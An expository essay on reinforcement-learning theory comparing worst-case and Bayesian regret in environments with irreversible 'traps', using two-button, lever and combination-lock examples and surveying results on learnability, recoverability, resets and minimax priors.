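# Bayesian and Worst-Case Regret When Some Mistakes Are Permanent

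## Environments, regret and traps

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn to act well in an unfamiliar environment. The agent, which might be a robot, a trading program or an animal, acts, sees what follows, collects some reward and adjusts. Theorists usually judge it by its regret, roughly the reward it misses because it started out ignorant. A good learner misses a lot of reward early on but very little later, so the early losses hardly matter over a long enough life.

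That reasoning assumes the early losses stop. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which can't make up for a crash by driving well afterward. When some possible environments contain such mistakes, requiring low regret in every possible environment is very different from requiring low regret on average across environments.

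### Environments, policies and discounted reward

At each time step, the agent picks an action from a finite set and receives an observation from another finite set. The history is the list of all actions and observations so far. An environment is a rule that takes a history and a new action and returns the probability of each observation. A policy is a rule that takes a history and returns the probability that the agent picks each action. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every possible history.

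*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* illustrates this with a bird in front of three levers. Each lever releases seeds with a fixed probability that the bird does not know, so three probabilities define the environment. "Always step on lever 3" is a policy, though a poor one. Environments can be much more complex. For example, a lever could release seeds half the time if the bird used it on its last turn, and every time otherwise. Because the rule may depend on the whole history, the first action can also determine everything that follows.

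Each step n brings a reward rₙ between 0 and 1. Over an endless life the plain sum of rewards can be infinite, so theorists shrink the weight of reward by a factor γ at each step, where γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1. The total is

U = (1−γ) Σ γⁿ rₙ, with n running over 0, 1, 2, …

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), so the factor 1−γ in front of the sum turns it into a weighted average of the rewards. A reward of 1 at every step therefore gives U = 1, and a reward of 0.6 at every step gives U = 0.6. The first k steps carry a share 1−γᵏ of the total weight. With γ = 0.99, the first hundred steps carry about 63% of it, and with γ = 0.9999, about 1%. We can think of 1/(1−γ) as the agent's planning horizon, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 10,000 steps for γ = 0.9999.

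### Regret in one environment and over a class

Write V(π, μ) for the expected value of U when policy π runs in environment μ, and V⋆(μ) for the highest value any policy reaches there. The regret of π in μ is

Reg(π, μ) = V⋆(μ) − V(π, μ).

Regret lies between 0 and 1 under this definition, which *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses. It compares the agent with a policy tailored to μ from the first step. That policy reflects the odds of each lever but not the outcome of any single pull, so bad luck adds nothing to regret. Many papers leave out the factor 1−γ, or add up undiscounted reward over T steps and let T grow, so their regret can grow with the horizon. Sublinear regret in those papers corresponds to regret that goes to 0 on the scale used here, and linear regret corresponds to regret that stays above some positive number.

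An agent that does not know μ starts with a hypothesis class H, the set of environments it treats as possible. The guarantees below cover only environments in H and can fail outside it. For example, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a policy that has almost no regret on any set of levers with fixed odds, but picks the worse action forever if the observations follow one particular regular pattern.

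There are two obvious ways to boil the regrets over a class down to one number. Worst-case regret is the largest of them:

max Reg(π, μ) over all μ in H

(strictly the least upper bound, if H is infinite). Bayesian regret needs a prior ζ, which assigns each environment a probability ζ(μ), and it is the average

Σ ζ(μ) Reg(π, μ).

A prior is non-dogmatic if it gives every environment in the class a probability above 0. Suppose a class has ten environments and a policy has regret 0.02 in nine of them and 0.6 in the tenth. The policy's worst-case regret is 0.6. Its Bayesian regret is 0.078 under a uniform prior and 0.31 under a prior that puts half its weight on the tenth environment.

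Bayesian regret equals the prior average of V⋆(μ) minus the prior average of V(π, μ). The first average does not depend on the policy, so minimising Bayesian regret is equivalent to maximising expected reward under the prior. A policy that does this is Bayes-optimal. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives the same equivalence for statistical decisions in general. Worst-case regret does not involve a prior.

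### What it means to learn a class

At a fixed γ, an agent can't be expected to achieve zero regret, because it loses some reward while finding out which lever is best. Suppose the bird tries each of its three levers a hundred times and then stays with the best one. The trial period carries 95% of the total weight if γ = 0.99, but only 3% if γ = 0.9999. As γ approaches 1, the weight of any fixed period of exploration approaches zero, and so does the regret it causes.

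The bird can do better still by exploring for longer when its horizon is longer. The limit γ→1 represents having enough time to learn. If the bird explores for about 1/√(1−γ) steps, the number of trials grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so its chance of settling on a clearly worse lever goes to 0. The trials carry about √(1−γ) of the total weight, and this share also goes to 0.

This is why the standard definition uses a family of policies, one for each γ. A class H is learnable if there is a family π_γ such that, for every μ in H, Reg(π_γ, μ) goes to 0 as γ→1. This is sometimes called "non-anytime" learnability, because the agent may know its horizon in advance and plan its exploration around it. A class with a single environment is trivially learnable, since the family can consist of the optimal policies for that environment. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and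 infra-Bayesianism* states that every class of lever problems with fixed odds is learnable, and that the same is true of every class of environments with finitely many hidden states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. Heuristically, both results hold because no short run of mistakes does too much harm in any environment of the class.

The definition requires regret to go to 0 in each environment separately, which in an infinite class can be weaker than requiring one bound that goes to 0 for all environments at once. For example, an agent might have two levers. The left one always gives a reward of 1/2. The right one gives 0 for the first k pulls and 1 after that, where k can be any whole number. The policy "always pull right" gets a return of γᵏ. For each k this tends to 1 as γ→1, so the regret goes to 0 and the class is learnable. But for any fixed γ < 1, however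 close to 1, some values of k are so large that γᵏ is practically 0 and the policy's regret is close to 1/2.

Giving up after m fruitless pulls does not restore the bound. If the next pull would have been the first to give a reward, giving up causes regret of at least γᵐ/2. If k is enormous, the m wasted pulls cause regret of (1−γᵐ)/2. These two amounts sum to 1/2, so at least one is 1/4 or more, whatever m and γ are. Randomising or alternating between the levers lowers this figure but cannot bring it to 0. Nothing in the example is irreversible, since a wasted pull loses only one step. The bound fails because the environments have no common speed of learning.

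Statistical learning theory, where the learner predicts but does not act on the world, has long distinguished these demands. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) separates learning rates that depend only on the amount of data from rates that may also depend on the rule to be learned, and from rates that may depend on the entire distribution behind the data. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (2026) gives a family of prediction problems in which always answering 1/2 achieves the best possible worst-case excess error, which stays at 1/4 no matter how much data arrives. Yet in each problem taken alone, the excess error can fall almost exponentially fast. In a finite class, if the excess error goes to 0 in each problem, the worst-case excess error does too, because it is the largest of finitely many numbers that all go to 0.

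### The two-button problem

The smallest example of a permanent mistake has two environments, X and Y, in which an agent can press button A or button B. In X, pressing A leads to reward 1 forever and pressing B leads to reward 0 forever. In Y, the rewards are swapped. The first press is final, and the agent sees nothing beforehand that distinguishes X from Y. Some versions add a third option, "stay", which gives a fixed reward s between 0 and 1 per step, leaves both buttons available and reveals nothing about them.

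The best value in either world is 1, for a policy that presses the right button immediately. Ignoring the step on which the press itself happens (its weight is only 1−γ), the regrets are:

| Choice | Regret in world X | Regret in world Y |
|---|---|---|
| Press A | 0 | 1 |
| Press B | 1 | 0 |
| Stay forever | 1−s | 1−s |

An agent can also stay for n steps before pressing A. Its regret is then (1−γⁿ)(1−s) in world X and 1−(1−γⁿ)s in world Y. With n = 100, γ = 0.9999 and s = 0.6, the regrets are 0.004 and 0.994, almost the same as for pressing A at once. The bird's three hundred trials also took up little of the total weight, only 3% at the same γ, but they gave it knowledge it could use. Here the agent can learn which world it is in only by making the irrevocable choice, so more time does not help, and no policy has low regret in both worlds.

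### What counts as a trap

The wrong button is a trap, a notion Kosoy defines precisely for finite Markov decision processes. These are environments with finitely many states, where the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. Each two-button world is such a process, with a starting state, a state with reward 1 and a state with reward 0.

Let V(state, γ) be the best discounted value the agent can get from a given state, and let Q(state, action, γ) be the best it can get if it takes that action and then acts optimally. In a finite process, V and Q converge to limits V⁰ and Q⁰ as γ→1. An action preserves long-run value if Q⁰(state, action) equals V⁰(state). Kosoy writes A⁰ for the set of such actions in a given state, and a trap is an action outside that set. People also use "trap" for the state the action leads to, such as the state with reward 0 forever.

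The set A⁰ is never empty, since some action is always at least as good as the rest. A machine that will wear out whatever the agent does is therefore not a trap. An action can be a trap even if the loss is uncertain or partial. Pressing a button that leads to reward 0 forever with probability 0.1, and otherwise changes nothing, has Q⁰ = 0.9 in a state where V⁰ = 1, so it is a trap. A mistake that lowers reward for a thousand steps and has no effect after that is not a trap, because those steps' share of the total goes to 0 in the limit.

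Staying for one step leaves both buttons unchanged, so "stay" has a Q⁰ of 1 and belongs to A⁰ in both worlds. But staying forever has regret 1−s, so avoiding traps is not sufficient for regret to go to 0, although it is necessary. Kosoy gives another example, using levers with fixed odds. Every pull is safe, so an agent that pulls at random never enters a trap, but its regret does not shrink unless all levers pay equally. Whether an action is a trap also depends on the environment. Button A is outside A⁰ in world Y and inside it in world X, so an agent that does not know which world it is in cannot tell from the button whether pressing it is a trap.

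### Where the question comes from

The two buttons come from an example in Marcus Hutter's 2000 paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The paper describes AIXI, an idealised agent whose prior covers every environment that a computer program can generate, with more weight on shorter programs. No single policy does nearly as well as the best policy for each of these environments, and two environments are enough to prove it. In both, the agent's first output leads either to heaven, with a credit of 1 in every later cycle, or to hell, with a credit of 0. The output that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other.

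Hutter responded by counting errors instead of lost credit. His measure takes the history the agent has actually produced, compares each of its choices with what an informed agent would choose at the same point, and counts a wrong choice as at most one error. The fatal output then counts as one error instead of a lifetime of lost credit, which Hutter thought fairer to an agent that had no information to go on.

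Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) take a similar approach in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*. They study γ-regret, which compares the reward at each step with the best discounted value still available from the agent's current state. Its advantage is that it can grow more slowly than time even when some states are unreachable from others. In the two-button problem, an agent that presses the wrong button incurs a γ-regret of about 1 on that step and none afterwards, because every action in hell is equally good. Plaut and colleagues observe that such an agent counts as a success. γ-regret is a reasonable test of whether an agent makes the best of its situation, but it gives almost no weight to how the agent got there, which is most of what matters when mistakes are permanent.

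Kosoy's 2018 research programme treats AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, as a question in learning theory. It uses the stricter measure of regret, counted from the first step in the limit γ→1. By this measure, the class of all computable environments is not learnable because it contains traps. A guarantee for a general-purpose agent therefore requires a compromise, such as covering fewer environments, drawing on knowledge from outside the agent, or promising good performance only on average under a prior.

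## Why no policy can guarantee low regret when traps are possible

### The lower bound

In the two-button problem without the "stay" option, a policy's regret in each world depends only on the probability q that it presses A. Its regret is 1−q in world X, where B is the wrong button, and q in world Y. The two regrets add to 1, so the larger is at least 1/2 whatever q is. Tossing a fair coin achieves exactly 1/2. These results hold for every γ.

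Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, prove the same result for undiscounted long-run average reward. Their example has one starting state and two states that the agent can never leave. In the worse of the two environments, a policy's long-run regret per step is 1−b, where b is the smaller of the probabilities it gives to the two actions. Since b is at most 1/2, the regret is at least 1/2. They attribute the failure to the agent passing through the starting state only once, whatever policy it follows. The agent therefore can't learn which action is better by trying both.

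More buttons can make things better or worse. Suppose there are N buttons, k of them good, and the class has one environment for every possible choice of the k good ones. Any given button is bad in a share 1−k/N of these environments. The policy's regret averaged over the class is therefore 1−k/N, and its worst-case regret can't be smaller than its average. With one good button out of ten the bound is 0.9, and with nine good buttons it is 0.1. Pressing a button at random achieves the bound in both cases. (The average here is only a device for proving something about the worst case. Averaging over a prior can also be a goal in its own right, which is the subject of the next section.)

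Now put back the option to stay, at a reward of s per step. Let w be the expected share of the total discounted weight that falls on steps where the agent is still staying. Staying looks the same in both worlds, so w is the same in both. On that share the agent loses 1−s per unit of weight. The remaining share, 1−w, comes after a press, and every press is wrong in exactly one of the two worlds, so on average over the two worlds the agent loses half of it. Its average regret is

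w(1−s) + (1−w)/2.

This lies between 1−s and 1/2, so the worst-case regret is at least the smaller of those two numbers. If s = 0.6, the bound is 0.4, and an agent can achieve it by staying forever. If s = 0.3, the bound is 0.5, and the agent can achieve it by tossing a coin. If the safe option pays 0.99, the worst-case regret can be only 0.01. But as long as s is below 1, the bound does not shrink as γ approaches 1, so the class is not learnable.

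Even without a trap in the strict sense, a single large enough loss can rule out low regret. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that sees an input in each of T rounds and either abstains or commits. Abstaining gives a reward of 0 and reveals nothing. Committing means running an existing policy that works on familiar inputs, and it gives a reward of at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. Suppose every input lies at distance T from the familiar ones. If committing would earn 1 every time, an agent that never commits forgoes T. If committing would instead lose LT−1 in a single round, an agent that commits even once loses that amount, so regret grows in proportion to T either way.

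### When traps defeat learning

Unlearnability is a property of a class of environments, not of a single environment, and it comes from uncertainty about where the traps are. X alone or Y alone is learnable, like any class with a single environment. A larger class is also learnable if the cliff is in the same place under every hypothesis.

This uncertainty can cause failure only if, roughly speaking, at least two hypotheses differ on whether some action is a trap, and the agent cannot tell them apart using only actions that are safe under every hypothesis still open. These conditions are not always sufficient. If "stay" gave a reward of 1 per step, X and Y would still differ about the buttons and the agent still could not safely tell them apart, but staying forever would have no regret in either.

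Checking hypotheses two at a time can also be misleading. Suppose exactly one of three buttons is bad, with one hypothesis for each button. Any two hypotheses share a safe button, so every pair forms a learnable class. No button is safe under all three, so the full class is not learnable, and by the formula above its worst-case regret is at least 1/3. Learnability depends on whether one way of acting does well under all the hypotheses that safe observation cannot rule out.

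Safe observation can be quite poor and still suffice. Suppose there is a label next to the buttons, and each time the agent reads it, it shows the good button with probability 0.6, with independent errors. A reading takes one step and earns nothing. The agent reads the label n times and presses the button that came up more often. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−0.02n). The readings take up at most n(1−γ) of the total weight. So in both worlds

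regret ≤ n(1−γ) + e^(−0.02n).

With γ = 0.9999 and 300 readings, the first term is 0.03 and the second is about 0.0025. If n grows like 50·ln(1/(1−γ)), both terms go to 0 as γ approaches 1, so the class is learnable. Any label accuracy above 1/2 is enough, though a less accurate label requires more readings. The wrong button is just as fatal as before, but the agent can now learn which one it is without pressing it. If the agent can read the label only once, this argument fails, because no later reading can correct an error.

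### Very broad classes

If a family of policies learns a class, it also learns every smaller class inside it. The bound of 1/2 therefore applies to any class that contains both X and Y, including the class of all computable environments, as Hutter's heaven-and-hell example illustrates.

For this class, the worst-case regret can be much higher than 1/2. Suppose the environment is a combination lock with k binary digits, and the agent's first k presses enter a code. One of the 2ᵏ codes leads to reward 1 forever, and the others lead to reward 0 forever. The agent gets no reward or hint while entering the code. This is the N-button problem with N = 2ᵏ and a short delay, so for some code the regret is at least γᵏ(1−2⁻ᵏ). With γ = 0.9999 and ten digits, this bound is 0.998. If k grows slowly as γ approaches 1, the bound approaches 1, the largest value regret can take. So over all computable environments,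 no policy has a better worst-case guarantee in the limit than a policy that collects no reward.

This is why AIXI, the Bayesian agent with a universal prior, has no interesting worst-case regret bound. The limitation applies to every policy, so changing AIXI's prior or its way of choosing actions would not remove it. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* instead narrows the class of environments. It calls a policy self-optimizing if its average value converges to the best possible value in every environment of the class. Some classes have no such policy, but if a class has one, the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over the class is also self-optimizing.

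### Ruling out traps

Bandits are the simplest class of problems in which a policy can guarantee low regret. In a bandit, as with the bird's levers, each action affects only the reward that immediately follows. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier work showing that, with K levers, worst-case regret over T steps is at least of order √(KT). Good algorithms achieve about that rate, so their regret per step is about √(K/T), which goes to 0. This guarantee relies on actions having no after-effects. Rewards must also be bounded, or at least have bounded expectation. Liaw and Plaut construct a case in which the possible losses are so large that any algorithm that always commits in the first round already has infinite expected regret.

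In a communicating decision process, actions can have after-effects, but the agent can always get from any state to any other. The diameter D is the expected travel time, by the fastest route, between the two states that are farthest apart. "Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning" gives a lower bound of order √(DSAT) on the regret over T steps with S states and A actions. So a mistake that takes a long time to undo can cause high regret even when it is reversible. If getting back takes about as long as the whole run, the bound is of order T, and no policy can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T. A trap makes D infinite because the agent can never get back.

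A slightly weaker assumption, weak communication, also allows states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. Wang and Si point out that the best long-run average reward in a weakly communicating process is the same from every starting state. In Kosoy's notation, V⁰ is then the same everywhere, so no action can lower it and A⁰ contains every action. Weak communication therefore rules out traps. Wang and Si also show that an agent can learn in this class, with expected regret per step going to 0 in every environment. They run an existing algorithm, whose regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors with high probability, in epochs of doubling length, restarting it at each epoch.

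*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) presents an algorithm for finite decision processes that include states the agent can never reach. In the video game Breakout, for instance, a wall with a hole only in its middle is a valid picture, but no sequence of moves produces it from a full wall. Optimistic algorithms can incur linear regret because they keep trying to reach such states in case the rewards there are high. The new algorithm avoids this and needs no prior knowledge, but it assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. This assumption rules out traps, and the two-button problem violates it on the first press.

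Two recent papers give stronger results for processes without traps. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) gives a single algorithm whose regret in every communicating process M is K(M)·log T plus smaller terms, where K(M) is the best possible constant. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) improves regret bounds for weakly communicating problems in which the agent must also respect constraints. The next wider class in that paper's ordering, multichain processes, includes the two-button example.

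When traps are possible, the new results without outside help are mostly impossibility proofs, like Wang and Si's. *Online Resource Allocation with an Endogenous Markov State* (2026) studies how to allocate limited resources over T steps when each decision also changes the state of the system. Its positive results require that, under the best long-run plan, the system can get from any state the plan uses to any other. Without this condition, there is a problem on which every policy has regret of at least T/4, or 1/4 on the scale used here. With it, an algorithm can get regret of order √T, or even a constant in favourable cases, but it needs a good deal of prior knowledge, because someone must tell it which set of states to aim for and how to get there. In the 2025 guarantee of Plaut and colleagues for multichain processes, the agent gets its knowledge by asking a mentor.

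All these processes have a state that the agent observes. For environments that may depend on the entire history, the corresponding condition is recoverability. It compares an agent that acts as badly as possible for t steps and then switches to the optimal policy with one that acts optimally throughout. The environment is recoverable if the difference in their expected value from step t onward goes to 0 as t grows. As with traps, unavoidable decay does not make an environment unrecoverable, but lasting damage that depends on the agent's behaviour does.

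Under the recoverability assumption and mild conditions on discounting, Leike and colleagues prove that posterior sampling has sublinear regret. Posterior sampling means drawing one hypothesis from the agent's current beliefs, following the best policy for it for a while, and then drawing again. They call the recoverability assumption unavoidable. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) shows why an algorithm would need something like it. Its policy for recoverable environments cycles through all the hypotheses, trying each one infinitely often. It follows a hypothesis until the average reward comes close to what the hypothesis predicts or the evidence counts against it. This works only if acting on a false hypothesis does no permanent harm. For example, a car that acts on the false hypothesis that a bridge will hold may be destroyed before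 it can try another hypothesis.

### Starting over

Episodes also limit the harm a mistake can do, because the agent returns to the start after H steps. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) works out an example that is nearly the N-button problem. In the first state, one of d−1 actions is valid, and all the others lead to a "cemetery" state with no reward for the rest of the episode. Over T episodes, the worst-case regret of any algorithm is at least (H/4) times the smaller of T and d−1, so the agent may have to enter the cemetery many times. But it can rule out one wrong action per episode, and it stops losing reward once it finds the valid one. Its total regret is then at most (d−2)H, and its regret per episode goes to 0. Without resets, the same agent would face a permanent worst-case regret of at least 1−1/(d−1).

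Resets are possible in a simulator or a board game, but not in much of the world. In *Online Markov Decision Processes with Terminal Law Constraints*, Marin Moreno (2026) calls resets often unrealistic and instead requires a policy to bring a group of agents back to their initial distribution over states after a fixed number of steps. This removes the need for an outside reset, but it can work only where a way back exists.

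Another approach keeps the episodes but drops the resets. Kosoy describes a version of episodic regret that compares two policies in each episode. Both follow the agent's own policy in all earlier episodes, but the second switches to optimal behaviour in the current one. The comparison therefore takes the effects of the agent's earlier actions as given. If the agent presses A in the first of 100 episodes in world Y, each 100 steps long, the result depends on whether there are resets. With resets, it can press B in every later episode, so its regret is about 100 and it collects about 9,900 in reward. Without resets, it stays in hell. The first episode still adds about 100 to its regret, but later episodes add none because the optimal policy also starts them in hell and gets 0. The episodic regret is again about 100, or 1% of the 10,000 steps, even though the agent never collects any reward.

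An agent can have low regret on this measure, or low γ-regret, and still be totally ruined. Aiming for low regret of this kind can even cause the ruin. Kosoy observes that algorithms that achieve sublinear regret of this kind in sufficiently general classes eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they never stop exploring.

The same is true of asymptotic optimality, which requires only that the agent's expected future reward approach the best achievable from its current situation. Some agents can meet this criterion even in the class of all computable environments. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) showed that no deterministic policy can meet the strong form of the criterion in that class if the discount function is computable. But *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq that meets the strong form when the planning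 horizon is bounded, by exploring more when it expects to learn more. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) recounts that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal because it explores too little.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, such as Inq, must keep trying everything unless the environment at some point guarantees it near-maximal reward forever. Eventually, every conceivable event either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. This includes the agent's own destruction, so the agent is either destroyed or becomes unable to destroy itself, which the paper calls being incapacitated.

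## What changes when regret is averaged over a prior

### Averaging does not remove the floor

It is tempting to think that a class with traps becomes learnable if regret only has to be small on average. It doesn't. Take the two-button problem without the "stay" option, and suppose the prior gives world X probability p. An agent that presses A with probability q has regret 1−q in X and q in Y, so its Bayesian regret is

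p(1−q) + (1−p)q.

This is linear in q, so its minimum is at an endpoint. Always pressing A gives 1−p and always pressing B gives p, so the lowest Bayesian regret any policy can achieve is min(p, 1−p). The discount factor γ does not appear in the formula, so a longer horizon doesn't help. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses a prior of 0.4 on one of these worlds and 0.6 on the other, so no policy has Bayesian regret below 0.4 in that example. The minimum can be small (0.01 at p = 0.99), but it is 0 only if the prior puts all its probability on one world.

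Some well-known theorems seem to contradict this. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Russo and Van Roy, 2013) considers an agent that returns to the start after every episode of τ steps. It proves that posterior sampling then has Bayesian regret of order τS√(AT) over T steps, up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. The bound holds for any prior, including priors over processes with traps. Regret stays low mainly because of the resets, not the averaging. If the whole run is one episode, then T = τ and the bound is larger than T, so it exceeds the total reward the agent could lose.

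### When the average goes to zero

The example illustrates a general theorem. Let H be a countable class (one whose environments can be listed, finitely or infinitely), ζ a non-dogmatic prior on H, and π_γ a family of policies. The Bayesian regret of π_γ goes to 0 as γ→1 exactly when Reg(π_γ, μ) goes to 0 for every μ in H. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a short proof.

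One direction takes a single line. Bayesian regret is a sum of terms ζ(μ)Reg(π_γ, μ), none of them negative, so each term is at most the whole sum. Dividing by ζ(μ) gives

Reg(π_γ, μ) ≤ (Bayesian regret of π_γ) / ζ(μ).

Since ζ(μ) is a fixed positive number, the left side goes to 0 whenever the Bayesian regret does.

For the other direction, let ε > 0. The prior probabilities add up to 1, so some finite set of environments has total probability at least 1−ε/2. The remaining environments contribute at most ε/2 to the Bayesian regret, because regret never exceeds 1. Regret goes to 0 in each environment in the finite set, so it is below ε/2 in all of them once γ is close enough to 1. The Bayesian regret is then below ε.

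It follows that if a countable class is learnable, the Bayes-optimal policies for any non-dogmatic prior learn it. Some family of policies has regret going to 0 in every environment, so its Bayesian regret goes to 0. The Bayes-optimal family does at least as well on average, so its Bayesian regret, and hence its regret in each environment, also goes to 0. The companion *proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning* reaches the same result with the dominated convergence theorem, a standard rule for when a limit and an infinite sum can be swapped. Conversely, if a countable class is not learnable, no non-dogmatic prior makes it learnable on average, though the choice of prior can raise or lower the average regret that remains.

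Both conditions are necessary. If the prior gives X probability 1, pressing A has Bayesian regret 0 but regret 1 in Y. Countability matters because no prior can give positive probability to every member of an uncountable class. Suppose a lamp flashes red or green at each step, with one environment for each possible infinite sequence of flashes, and the prior treats the flashes as fair coin tosses. Pressing a lever always gives reward 1, and not pressing gives 0. Consider a policy that starts pressing only after it sees a green flash. Its Bayesian regret is (1−γ)/(1−γ/2), which goes to 0 as γ approaches 1, since a long run of red is very unlikely. But if the lamp is always red, the policy's regret is 1 for every γ.

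The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. In the earlier example with two levers, the right one starts giving reward only after k pulls. With γ = 0.9999, always pulling right does worse than always pulling left only if k is above 6,931. If the prior gives k probability 2⁻ᵏ, such values are so unlikely that the Bayesian regret is practically 0, even though the worst-case regret is still close to 1/2. So in an infinite class, Bayesian regret can go to 0 even when no single bound that goes to 0 holds for the whole class.

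A prior with more weight on large k slows this down. If the chance that k exceeds n is 1/log₂(n+2), the same reasoning guarantees only that Bayesian regret is below 0.04 at γ = 0.9999. A horizon a hundred times as long lowers that bound to 0.026.

### A number for every policy

When there are traps, policies that are almost equally bad in the worst case can have very different Bayesian regret. On the ten-digit combination lock at γ = 0.9999, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least 0.998. But if the prior gives one code probability 0.3, entering that code has a Bayesian regret of about 0.7, and if the prior gives it 0.9, the regret is about 0.1. The prior therefore provides a clear reason to enter that code, although it doesn't make the class any more learnable.

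The two criteria can also lead to different actions. Here is the two-button problem with a safe option that pays s = 0.6 and a prior that gives X probability p = 0.7:

| Choice | Regret in X | Regret in Y | Bayesian regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press A | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Press B | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Toss a coin for A or B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stay forever | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

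An agent that minimises Bayesian regret presses A, and an agent that minimises worst-case regret stays. The second agent gives up 0.1 on average to avoid a 30% chance of losing everything. I don't think either choice is a mistake.

The expected rewards are p for pressing A, 1−p for pressing B and s for staying, so the lowest Bayesian regret is min(p, 1−p, 1−s). With s = 0.6, pressing A is best if p is above 0.6, pressing B is best if p is below 0.4, and staying is best in between. The worst-case criterion ignores p, so the agent still stays at p = 0.99, with a Bayesian regret of 0.4 instead of the 0.01 it would have from pressing A.

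The meaning of 0.3 depends on where the prior comes from. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a prior that states the agent's beliefs from one that describes how nature picks the environment. If a factory wires 70% of its machines as X and 30% as Y, then 0.3 is the average regret over many agents that each press A on a new machine. If the prior is only a belief, 0.3 is the regret the agent expects, and that expectation may be wrong. In both cases, each individual agent's regret is either 0 or 1.

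### From the average to a single environment

The inequality in the proof, regret in μ ≤ Bayesian regret / ζ(μ), turns an average guarantee into one for each environment. The bound is useful when the Bayesian regret is small compared with the environment's prior probability. Under a uniform prior on ten environments, a Bayesian regret of 0.001 means that regret is at most 0.01 in each. Osband and colleagues use the same idea to extend their result to any single decision process with positive prior probability.

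Dividing Bayesian regret by a world's probability gives a bound on regret in that world, but with traps this bound tends to be uninformative just where we need it. At p = 0.99, the Bayesian regret of pressing A is 0.01 and world Y has probability 0.01. The bound on regret in Y is therefore 0.01/0.01 = 1, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1. A sharper inequality wouldn't help, because the regret in Y is 1. Changing p wouldn't help either, because pressing A has Bayesian regret 1−p and Y has probability 1−p, so their ratio is always 1.

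In other cases the bound is loose. Staying forever at p = 0.7 has a regret of 0.4 in both worlds, but the inequality gives upper bounds of 0.57 for X and 1.33 for Y.

Even when a Bayesian regret bound can be converted into a worst-case bound, the result can be much weaker. Kosoy considers N equally likely hypotheses and an agent that can hand decisions to an advisor, and proves a bound on Bayesian regret. Multiplying this bound by N gives a worst-case bound. With the best choice of the algorithm's parameters, the Bayesian bound grows like N^(1/2)·(1−γ)^(1/4) and the worst-case bound like N^(3/2)·(1−γ)^(1/4), ignoring a slowly growing logarithm and everything that doesn't depend on N or γ. If the number of hypotheses doubles, the agent needs a planning horizon about 4 times as long to keep the Bayesian bound the same, and about 64 times as long to keep the worst-case bound the same.

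Markov's inequality answers a slightly different question, how probable a large regret is under the prior. For any c > 0,

prior probability that Reg(π, μ) ≥ c is at most (Bayesian regret of π) / c.

A Bayesian regret of 0.01 therefore means at most a 2% chance of a regret of 0.5 or more. For pressing A at p = 0.7 and c = 1, the inequality gives a bound of 30%, which is the true chance. For staying, the bound on the chance of a regret of 0.5 or more is 80%, although the true chance is 0. A certain, moderate loss and a small chance of ruin can have the same average regret.

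*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) makes the same criticism of the posterior sampling bound, which allows the algorithm to learn slowly in some hard decision processes. Later algorithms combine posterior sampling with optimism about unfamiliar actions, and have tight bounds even in the worst case. Those algorithms are for episodic problems, where a good worst-case guarantee is possible, but no algorithm can have one in the two-button problem.

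### The least favourable prior

An average can't exceed a maximum, so the lowest Bayesian regret under any prior is a lower bound on the best possible worst-case regret. The prior that gives the highest lower bound is the least favourable prior, the one under which even the Bayes-optimal policy has the most regret. The minimax theorem states that, under certain conditions, this bound is exact:

lowest worst-case regret of any policy = highest value, over all priors, of the lowest Bayesian regret.

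We can check this on the two buttons. Without "stay", the lowest Bayesian regret is min(p, 1−p). Its maximum is 1/2, at p = 1/2, which equals the worst-case bound in the previous section. If "stay" pays 0.6, its regret is 0.4, so the lowest Bayesian regret never exceeds 0.4. Every p from 0.4 to 0.6 reaches this maximum and is therefore least favourable, and 0.4 is again the worst-case bound. If "stay" pays 0.3, its regret is 0.7, so adding it does not change the lowest Bayesian regret.

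Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the equality for finitely many decision processes with finitely many states and actions, a known reward function and a finite horizon. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) gives the simplest version of the argument for bandits, as a game in which an experimenter chooses the policy and nature chooses the environment. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then gives the result. The experimenter must be allowed to randomise; otherwise, the best worst-case regret in the two-button problem without "stay" would be 1 instead of 1/2.

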